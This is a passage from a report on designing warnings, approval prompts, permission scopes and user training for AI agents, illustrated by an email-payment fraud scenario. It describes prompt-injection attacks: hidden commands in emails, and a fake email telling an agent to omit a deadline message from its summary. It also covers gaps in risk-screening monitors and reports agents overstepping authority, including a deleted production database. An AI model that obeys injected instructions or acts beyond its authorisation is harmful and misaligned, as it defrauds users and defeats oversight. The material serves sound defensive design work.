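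The third rule seems to conflict with the studies by Krol and Felt, in which clearer text had little or no effect on behaviour. But those texts described a type of danger, such as a file that might be harmful. The warnings Petelka tested beside links showed the real address of the particular link, which a user could compare with the one she expected. An agent should likewise warn that a supplier's account number differs from the one on file, rather than that supplier fraud is common.

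Browser data also support putting the decisive fact in the warning itself rather than behind a link. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings in 2013.

### When the detector is weak

Browser warnings about phishing worked well partly because they were nearly always right. An agent's warning may rest on a much weaker detector, and even a good detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Petelka and colleagues consider a phishing detector that wrongly flags 1.35% of harmless items when one email in 2,000 is phishing. They estimate that it would produce 1.8 million false alarms a day worldwide, but they appear to have applied the error rate to the phishing emails. Applying it to the legitimate ones gives about 3.6 billion, or about 27 false alarms for every phishing email.

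The software can reduce interruptions by saving them for emails that could cause serious harm. Other flagged emails could carry a passive label. Suppose that 20 of those 1,999 legitimate emails ask the agent to make a payment or change bank details, and that the detector is wrong about 1.35% of them too. Interrupting only for flagged emails of this kind would then produce one false alarm in roughly 7,400 emails. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because a genuine change of bank details looks much like a fraudulent one.

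An agent can also time its warnings better than a browser can. *How to Design Browser Security and Privacy Alerts* (Shepherd and Renaud, 2018) collects guidelines from 72 papers, including a finding that alerts annoy people most during a complex task and less between tasks. A browser has to warn someone as soon as she clicks a link, because she is waiting for the page. The office manager may be doing something else while her agent works, so its software can hold the Harlow payment and prompt her about it when she returns.

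Some dangers shouldn't prompt a question to the user. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) summarises guidelines by Microsoft's usable security team, which recommend interrupting people only when they absolutely need to be involved and can realistically make a better-informed choice. The office manager can find out whether Harlow has changed banks, but she knows no more than the software about a hidden command. The table applies these principles to her inbox. The treatments it lists are inferences, and nobody has tested them as a set.

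| What the software finds | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line that supplies a newsletter's inbox preview | No warning | Many ordinary emails contain one |
| A hidden command to change a supplier's account | Remove it, record it and mark the whole email as suspect in the summary | She has nothing to add, but the visible text may be false too |
| A link on a list of known phishing sites | Leave it unopened and say so where the summary mentions it | Such lists are rarely wrong |
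| A first email from an unfamiliar domain that asks for nothing | Passive label | Most new correspondents are harmless |
| A visible request to pay a supplier into a new account | Interrupt before any change or payment | She can phone the supplier |

Active warnings should also look different from the agent's routine messages. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that habituation to ordinary notifications may carry over to security warnings. If "Six invoices scheduled" and "Harlow's account number has changed" appear in the same kind of box, the office manager may dismiss both.

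### Warning about something the user never saw

Someone who sees a browser warning has just clicked a link and usually remembers why. She can look at the address or return to the email, as the Firefox users did. If an agent tells her only that it has "detected suspicious content", she has nothing to examine. The message should identify the email, describe the request in it, and state whether the agent has already acted on that request.

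The choices a warning should offer depend on whether the harm has already occurred. A browser's phishing warning normally appears before the user has entered anything, so leaving the page keeps them safe. An agent's alert may come after the harm has occurred, as in HAT-Lab's email task. "Allow" and "Deny" are useless by then, and the user needs to be able to stop the agent, cancel any scheduled payments and restore any deleted messages.

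If the agent hasn't acted yet, the safe default is to do nothing until the user answers. Closing or ignoring the prompt should leave a payment unsent. Yan's countdown, which lets the agent go ahead unless the user objects, suits archiving a message but not paying a new account. A refusal should also rule out the payment itself, not just one tool call, because the agent might otherwise try to pay the same account another way.

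Opinionated design could make the safe choice more prominent, but it can also work against the user. A bright "Approve" button beside a pale "Deny" link would presumably push people towards approval, and a company that wants its agent to finish tasks quickly has a reason to design the buttons that way.

Where a warning should appear depends on who will act. It belongs in the approval prompt if the agent is about to pay, and in the summary, next to the new account number, if the agent is only summarising. A banner saying that some emails may be unsafe would be too far from the claim about Harlow.

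The software could even adapt the disabled link from Petelka's experiments. The summary would leave out the new account number, and she would have to open a panel to see it. The panel would also show the old account number, the unfamiliar domain and the phone number already on file, so she couldn't pay the criminal from the summary without being shown the evidence against him. This is untested for payments, and she could still copy the number from the original email.

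## Keeping repeated prompts from being approved by habit

People may answer a prompt carefully the first time but by reflex after seeing many more. The testers who reviewed commands for Anthropic refused about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Warning fatigue is the broader decline in attention and compliance when people face many warnings or prompts, and it has at least three causes. One is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, so the office manager stops noticing a box she has seen many times. She may also have learned that her agent's requests are nearly always harmless. Or she may understand a request and decide that checking it isn't worth her time. Each cause needs its own remedy, since making the box brighter won't help someone who has read the request and sees no reason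 to check it.

### What repetition does to attention

When people first see a warning, their brains form a model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares the warning with that model and responds less if they match. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) observed this effect with brain scans. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. The study also found that polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next, were much more resistant to habituation.

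In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 160 pictures of warnings, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that kept changing, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red or jiggling.

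Rating warnings inside a scanner is unlike ordinary computer use, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday, the students had to install and rank three apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as permission to delete their photos.

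At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among students whose notice always looked the same and 76% among those whose notice kept changing. They saw fewer than five notices a day on average, so even a few prompts a day can make people less careful.

Something besides inattention may have contributed to the overall decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were secure, so students who ignored a notice presumably came to no harm and may have concluded that the next one didn't matter either. Because both groups had that experience, the 21-point gap between them is better evidence for habituation than the overall decline. The measure covered only apps with forbidden permissions, so it can't show whether the changing notices also put people off harmless apps.

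Repetition also makes people miss changes in what a prompt says. Vance and colleagues summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. In the first, from 2013, people clicked through the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, from 2014, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. An office manager who has just approved a dozen correct payments could similarly miss a new account number, even if the prompt shows it.

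Designers can try to make people pay attention. Korka and colleagues list several measures that have worked in experiments, including making people interact with the decisive information before they can continue. In another experiment, reviewed by Vance and colleagues, randomly changing the position of a warning's buttons made people ignore it less often in risky situations. The prompt for Harlow's new account could require the office manager to type the account's last four digits. But she might learn to copy them without thinking, much as bank customers copied the code from a text message and overlooked the wrong account number beside it.

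### Learning that prompts are harmless

Someone can pay full attention to a prompt and still approve it because earlier ones were harmless. If 499 of every 500 requests are harmless, a user who approves all of them is right 99.8% of the time, and she may not learn about the harmful one until much later. Of the people who ignored the PDF warning in Krol's experiment, 56% said it was because they saw warnings every day. That answer is consistent with both habituation and learning from false alarms.

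People can apply what they learn from one prompt to another. Korka and colleagues describe how participants in Sunshine's certificate study remembered their responses to earlier warnings and applied them to other websites. People may learn from consent dialogs in a similar way. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested different versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, presumably because years of having to click "I accept" had made it a habit.

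These studies only indirectly support the proposal in *The Fog of Warnings* that habits from ordinary notifications carry over to warnings, but the precaution is easy to take. If the office manager has to press "OK" each time her agent reports that it has scheduled an invoice, she gets daily practice at pressing "OK". A report of finished work shouldn't need a click.

Giving prompts a new colour or animation won't change what people have learned about false alarms. That will change only if a larger share of the prompts deserve a refusal, which usually means removing prompts for harmless actions.

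### The price of checking

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often being rational. The advice costs everyone effort every day, but helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. He proposes that advice is worth following only if

cost of the effort < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

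Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than that costs users more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing. He put annual losses in the United States at $60 million and the online population at 180 million, which is 33 cents per user, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage. If every user spent one minute a day on precautions, he calculated, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year. He also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm.

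The figures are old and concern consumers, whose banks usually refunded them. A firm that pays a criminal has much more to lose. Herley also infers from users' behavior as a group that they are rational, which doesn't prove that any of them weigh drawbacks against benefits. But his inequality can show which approval prompts deserve careful reading.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that stated the consequence took people about 17 seconds longer than the basic one and cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. If the office manager's time costs $30 an hour, those 17 seconds cost 14 cents. Lowering the chance of approving a fraudulent $4,180 payment by 31 percentage points saves about $1,300 on average. The extra reading pays for itself if more than about one payment request in 9,000 is fraudulent.

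Suppose the agent asks whether to archive an email, and a mistake would cost her $5 worth of search time. Spending the same 17 seconds on each request is worthwhile only if more than one in 11 is wrong. She would be right to skim prompts about archiving. If payment prompts look the same and arrive among them, she will probably skim those too.

### What programmers approve

Most evidence about fatigue with agents comes from programming. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Neither number proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence of habituation, but learning could also explain it, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had also seen about 50 harmless requests.

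Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

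The volunteers paid closer attention to some requests than others, as we would expect from Herley's argument. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They were describing their own behaviour, so they were probably less careful than they reported.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. A few reports had both problems.

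The reports can't show how often approving by habit leads to harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Poor review was also rarely the only problem. Zhong and colleagues faulted the model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218.

One of their examples combines an uninformative prompt with an option to stop being asked. A user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt shows a dense line of shell commands and an option not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the user has access to. If the user chooses that option, Codex will stop asking before disastrous edits as well as harmless ones.

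It's hard to know whether programmers or ordinary users would do worse. Programmers can often read a command and can usually restore an earlier version of a damaged file. The office manager can't read the command behind a payment or undo the payment, but she knows her suppliers and should see far fewer prompts. Yan's participants came from outside the software industry, but each answered at most 18 prompts, too few to show how people behave after months with an agent.

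### Remedies and what they cost

Varying a prompt's design mainly addresses habituation. The other remedies in the table reduce the number of prompts, which can help with all three causes if the remaining prompts are the important ones. The last column lists signs a designer could look for in the product's logs. These signs are inferences, and nobody has tested how reliable they are.

| Remedy | What it gives up | How its failure would show in the logs |
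|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt's appearance | A consistent look that helps people recognise a fake prompt | Decisions slow down after each change, then speed up again |
| Hold changes for one final review | The chance to correct the agent early | Users accept long lists within seconds |
| Approve a whole plan | The agent's freedom to respond to what it finds | Frequent amendments that users approve at once |
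| Reuse an earlier approval within limits | A fresh look at each similar case | Users keep choosing the widest option, or undo actions that ran under an old approval |
| Confine the agent in a sandbox | Work that needs files or services outside it | Repeated requests to run outside it, or sessions with it switched off |
| Screen actions by risk | The user's view of whatever the screen allows | Users reverse actions the screen allowed, or approve nearly everything it refers to them |

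**Holding changes for a final review.** Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual, with fewer interactions. In 11 other tasks, a command had hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and reversed them in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

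The office manager's agent could similarly save its replies and payments as drafts until the end of the day. But neither result measures how carefully a person would read the final list, and someone could easily approve 60 changes with one quick click. People may also dislike waiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during the task rather than once at the end.

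Users seem to engage more when approving a plan than when approving single requests, but a plan made before the agent reads any emails can't account for the requests in them. If the office manager's plan covers only payments to accounts on file, she has to review every genuine change of account as an amendment to the plan. This works well for one or two changes a week, but with 20 a day she would be back to answering repeated prompts.

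**Reusing an approval within limits.** "Always allow" is a tempting answer to fatigue, but it usually covers a whole tool. A user who always allows an agent to send email has allowed it to send any file to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that gives each approval a boundary with four parts:

- where the agent gets its input, such as one folder
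- where the output goes, such as one recipient
- how sensitive the data is
- what the action does, such as reading or deleting

ConLeash compares each new action with the boundaries the user has already approved. An action that fits inside one runs without a prompt. If it goes beyond them in any of the four respects, ConLeash asks the user again and offers several wider or narrower boundaries. Users can also set absolute rules that later approvals can't override, such as never sending outsiders any file that isn't in a project folder.

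Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions run because an earlier approval covered them, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

This is promising evidence that people will accept limits if the software offers them. It is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows which options people chose, not whether they refused actions that crossed a boundary. ConLeash also offered several lasting permissions while the ordinary prompt offered one, which may explain part of the increase.

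In a separate test on recordings of 50 real programming sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 actions that crossed an earlier boundary, while Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Most of that difference arises because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and an action can go beyond what the user approved without being dangerous. ConLeash relies on a language model to work out each action's boundary, so it can get one wrong. It also couldn't turn three of the participants' 48 absolute rules into working ones because they were too vague (for example, "don't touch my photos").

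For the office manager, what a permission covers matters more than how many prompts it saves. If she always allows payments to "Harlow Packaging", the permission also covers the criminal's account. If she instead always allows payments of up to $5,000 to the account ending 2207, the criminal's new account number triggers a prompt.

**Confining the agent.** Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as a way to let Claude Code work freely within set boundaries and ask for permission less often. A sandbox reduces the damage an agent can do, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read and alter a project folder it can write to.

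Sandboxes can also bring back the fatigue they are meant to relieve. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs, such as running a project's tests. The software then asked whether to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated requests pushed users to switch the sandbox off. An email agent is harder to confine than a programming agent because its job is to communicate with people outside.

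Auto mode uses a reviewing model to screen actions by risk in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders what the filter flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

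Screening can change what users learn from prompts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the software refers only the ones the reviewer flags to the user. At Anthropic's error rates, she would see about 40 harmless requests and 17 harmful ones. Nearly a third of her prompts would deserve a refusal, compared with one in 500 if she reviewed everything, so she would learn to read them. However, about three harmful actions would run without her seeing them. If she had reviewed everything, she might well have approved those three anyway after thousands of harmless requests, but there would at least be a record that she had been asked.

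### How long an approval should last

Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that products have no principled way to narrow those permissions again. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which they trace to a configuration that gave the agent more access than its task needed. Claude Code's auto mode does narrow some permissions by suspending any rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

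Browser makers faced a similar question when deciding how long a browser should remember that a user clicked through a certificate warning. If the period is too short, users keep seeing a warning they have already judged to be a false alarm, but if the decision never expires, one mistake becomes permanent. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt compared six policies in a field experiment over several months, and Chrome adopted one that remembers the decision for a week.

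A week wouldn't suit every approval. If Harlow sends one invoice a month, a week-long permission will expire before the next invoice arrives, and the office manager will get as many prompts as if she had never granted it. To reduce prompts, a permission has to last longer than the usual gap between uses. But it should be shorter when a mistake would do more harm, so permission to replace a supplier's account number should cover one change and then end.

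An approval can also end when the facts behind it change. Permission to pay Harlow could last until the account number or the usual size of the invoices changes, so a new account number would stop the payment however recently she had given permission. The permission could also lapse after, say, three months without a payment, to cover suppliers she no longer uses and has forgotten she approved. ConLeash doesn't yet support even a simple limit such as "allow for today".

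Software shouldn't grant lasting permission merely because the user has approved the same thing many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If the office manager has approved 30 replies in under two seconds each, she probably wasn't reading them, and an offer to approve all future replies would base a lasting permission on her inattention. The logs can also show whether permissions last too long or expire too soon. If more and more permissions go unused for months, they should probably expire sooner. If users renew nearly every expired permission within a second or two, expiry is only giving them another prompt to click through.

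## Deciding how much to rely on training users

Even a good prompt leaves some decisions to the user, so employers may hope to train people to make those decisions well. Nobody yet knows how well people can learn new cues for agents, but training against phishing gives some idea of what to expect. Many companies use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake.

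### What training achieved for email

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Each employee received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups got training, which was either a static page or interactive questions, and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

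On average, trained employees' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees also had to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who were overdue.

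Employees completed only 24% of the embedded training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

An earlier trial found that training did harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company were each sent eight simulated phishing emails. Half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and more often took a dangerous action such as entering a password. The page may have given people a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, although only 151 people completed the survey.

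Warnings worked much better in the same experiment. Employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group without warnings clicked 3,964 times. These warnings appeared only on simulated emails, so they were more reliable than a real detector's would be.

A later trial suggests that training works mainly as a reminder. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who entered their details on a fake site saw a training page. Others instead got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who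 got the warning email. These percentages represent only about ten people, one person and two people, but both groups also did better than the control group in the broader comparisons, where the training page showed no advantage over the warning email.

Compulsory training didn't help the people who had failed twice, and offering a box of chocolates for correct reports didn't increase the number of correct reports. In interviews, people who had failed repeatedly often already knew the standard advice. One who had clicked on all three links said, "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working." The trial didn't test a reminder without either training material or a threat, so it can't show that a friendly monthly note would work as well.

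### Why other studies look more favourable

Many smaller studies have found that training helps. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, reports that training can improve people's ability to detect it, especially if they have just fallen for a fake attack, but concludes that current training doesn't protect users effectively. In *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), a randomised trial with 151 people, those who had a three-minute lesson on threats involving AI scored 7.87 percentage points higher on security tasks.

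These findings can be true alongside the disappointing field trials because laboratory tests measure whether people can recognise phishing when asked to look for it, while simulated emails at work measure whether they do so while thinking about something else. Laboratory volunteers also study the training material, for 15 minutes in one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite. The benefit fades too, and other studies they cite found that improvements in quiz scores disappeared after one to five months.

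Some workplace studies only compare click rates before and after training. If a company sent the vacation email first and the Outlook email six months later, its click rate could fall from 31% to 2% even if employees had learned nothing. Even in a randomised trial, the result can depend on which outcome is measured. In the study with three emails, the training page reduced how often people entered their details but did not significantly reduce how often they clicked.

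The evidence is strongest for interactive training. In the health-system trial, people who had completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. But they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed static training showed no such improvement, as they would have if carefulness were the whole explanation. However, answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the button at the end of a page, so the people who finished interactive training may have been more careful than those who finished static training.

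The content of the page may matter as well. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Someone who clicked on one email was more likely to click on the next, mostly because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

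The increase almost vanished when the page appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger when the page marked the warning signs in the email. This suggests that teaching people what to do may work better than teaching them what to spot. But the university didn't randomly assign the pages, and each page accompanied a different email, so it's hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

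### Habits that don't depend on suspicion

Training people to spot bad emails will be even less useful if an agent reads their email for them, because the agent's summary may leave out the signs they learned to look for. The office manager could instead learn habits to follow whenever a certain ordinary event happens, such as a change of bank details, even if nothing seems wrong. The lessons in the table are inferred from how agents work and have not been tested.

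| Habit | When she does it | Must she detect a problem? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a supplier on a saved number before accepting new bank details | Whenever the details change | No | The agent doesn't tell her they changed |
| Open her bank's site from her own bookmark | Whenever she logs in | No | The agent logs in for her |
| Let a password manager fill in passwords | Whenever a site asks for one | No, the software compares the domain | She types the password in by hand |
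| Open the source behind an answer | Before acting on a claim that matters | Yes, once she has opened it | The source is the fraudulent email |
| Stop at an unexpected request | When something surprises her | Yes | The fraud resembles her normal work |

The first habit would stop the Harlow payment even if the email had no errors and came from Harlow's real account. The last habit probably wouldn't, because she expects an invoice from Harlow.

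It is still worth teaching people to open the original source rather than just ask the agent to explain itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's answer when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document. Searching the web isn't always a safe check either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with lower digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results when they searched to verify something. An office manager who searches for Harlow's phone number could end up on the criminal's website, so the training has to tell her to use a number she already had.

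If a habit is simple enough to teach as a rule, software can often enforce it, for example by holding new bank details until the user has phoned the supplier. Training can then be limited to explaining why the call matters and which number to use. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may get more for their money from password managers and hardware security keys than from training.

### Trials of training for people who use AI

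No published trial appears to have trained people to use AI agents safely and then measured their behaviour with an agent days or weeks later. Companies already sell such training. KnowBe4's *Cybersecurity Awareness Training for AI* promotes lessons that help employees recognise unsafe interactions with AI. The research so far covers related skills or measures something other than later behaviour:

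- In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.
- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, but measured people's attitudes immediately afterwards.
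- *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tried to teach people when a model would fail. They became better at predicting its failures in 10 subjects and worse in 4.
- People who tried *TrainShield* (2026), which gives security lessons during ordinary computer use, rated it highly after about two weeks. The study measured their opinions, not whether they behaved more safely.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) did include a delayed test. About 2,200 people in three countries saw misleading images, some with corrections from a chatbot, and judged images without help a week later. The researchers conclude that engaging with a chatbot doesn't replace slower teaching about AI. Their study concerned misinformation, though, not agents that act for a user.

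Simulated attacks might teach people more than a lecture would. Li and colleagues recommend them because over 90% of the people who noticed an attack after a reminder or an alert said they would be more careful in future, though this was only a stated intention. A company's usual fake emails won't be enough if an agent reads the inbox first, because they will test the agent, and an employee who never clicks the link never sees the training page. The exercise would have to show employees the attack's effects, such as a false summary or a payment prompt.

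### Pooling reports from many users

Training is meant to make every user good at spotting fraud, but a company can benefit even if only a few people notice it. In the 15-month trial, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the study.

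Lain and colleagues also searched for emails similar to the real phishing that employees reported in the last five months. They found 252 large campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails, and employees' reports could have exposed these campaigns soon after they began. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to make only about 1.5 decisions a day for more than 21,000 users.

The researchers counted 68% of the reports as accurate, but that figure appears to include reports of the company's own simulated emails. Of the other 7,191 emails people reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so only about 18% were dangerous. That rate is acceptable if a report triggers a closer look, but not if it automatically blocks the sender.

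A report button for an agent would need to capture more than an email. It could work like this:

1. The user presses "Report" beside a summary, link or approval prompt, and the software pauses any related action.
2. The software attaches the original content, the agent's summary and a record of what the agent did, since the user may not know which email caused the problem.
3. A slower check, and a person if necessary, decides whether the content is harmful.
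4. The software searches for similar content in other users' accounts and holds any actions that came from it.
5. The user learns the result.

The second step matters because information is harder to trace once an agent has retrieved and transformed it, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) explains. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* also points out that when an AI tool influences an employee's decision, ordinary logs record only what the employee did. If the office manager pays the criminal after reading a misleading summary, the bank's record shows an ordinary payment by her.

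Pooling users' reports works only if enough people notice something wrong. Suppose a fraudulent email reaches 100 users and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If summaries hide so much that each user's chance falls to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%. If the criminal writes only to the office manager, nobody else can report the email before she pays.

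Some attacks leave nothing for the user to report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email contains instructions for an agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal but lacks that message. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

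The agent's software can report attacks that users never see. Developers already collect some attacks this way. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests for injection detectors, dates each injection by when a live system detected it. If the software finds a hidden command in one user's inbox, it could search other inboxes for the same command without waiting for a user to report it.

The model itself is less dependable at reporting attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version trained to resist injections. Both correctly refused to send an unauthorised email, but the results suggest that the extra training made the model worse at reporting suspicious content when instructed to. An agent that ignores an attack without reporting it protects its own user but does not warn the next person who receives the same email.

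## Testing a design before release

Users' reports can expose a bad approval prompt only after real attacks have reached people, so designers need to test the prompt before release. The procedure below combines the better features of the experiments described above. No published study appears to have used all of these features.

1. State the threat: who the attacker is, what he can write or edit, and what outcome counts as harm.
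2. Build harmful and harmless cases in pairs that differ only in the facts that should decide the matter.
3. Don't tell participants that the study is about security.
4. Include a group that reads the original content without an agent.
5. Measure the unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful requests that people approve) and the legitimate approval rate (the share of harmless ones).
6. Ask people how confident they are in their decisions.
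7. Continue for several weeks, with few harmful cases.
8. Before collecting data, fix the number of participants, the analysis and the result that would stop the release.

For the office manager, the threat might be a criminal who can email her but can't edit her records, and the harm might be a payment into his account. The test should also account for attackers who adapt to the design. When Hossain and colleagues used attacks adapted to their monitor, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 75%.

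Pairs stop participants from succeeding with a crude rule. If every harmful case involved new bank details and no harmless case did, a participant could get a perfect score by refusing all bank changes, but that rule would fail at a firm whose suppliers sometimes change banks. One pair could be a genuine email and a fraudulent one, each asking for Harlow to be paid into a new account. If the participant called Harlow's usual phone number, an experimenter would answer and confirm only the genuine change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, used pairs to test agents instead of people. In 91 pairs, the two tasks differed in whether an unauthorised action would cause direct harm.

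Holding the payment while she phones is the right response to both Harlow emails, so the study should record where the money ends up as well as which button she presses first. The group without an agent also needs this measure, because it has no approval prompts to answer. HAT-Lab had no group without an agent, so it couldn't show whether agents made people easier to deceive.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows one way to hide a test's purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. The software changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it. Researchers who mislead participants like this should get ethical approval and explain the deception afterwards.

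Short test sessions can miss the effect of repetition. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, whereas the students in Vance's app experiment became much less careful over three weeks. Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which some consequence statements are wrong or incomplete, to find out whether people catch the errors. A long test could include a few such statements.

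Confidence matters because a user who feels sure has little reason to check further. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score improved from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the fullest prompt, which stated the consequence.

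Most of that improvement comes from people being right more often. They decided correctly 68.3% of the time with the conventional prompt and 80.8% with the fullest. If they had given those percentages as their confidence every time, they would have scored 0.216 and 0.155. Their actual scores were only slightly better, so their confidence did little to separate good decisions from bad ones with either prompt.

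### Separating judgment from caution

The approval rates for harmful and harmless requests can show whether a prompt helps people judge better or only makes them refuse more. Signal detection theory separates these effects. It assumes that each request arouses some suspicion in the user, and that harmful requests arouse more on average. Suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of request, and the two curves overlap. The user denies a request when her suspicion passes a threshold.

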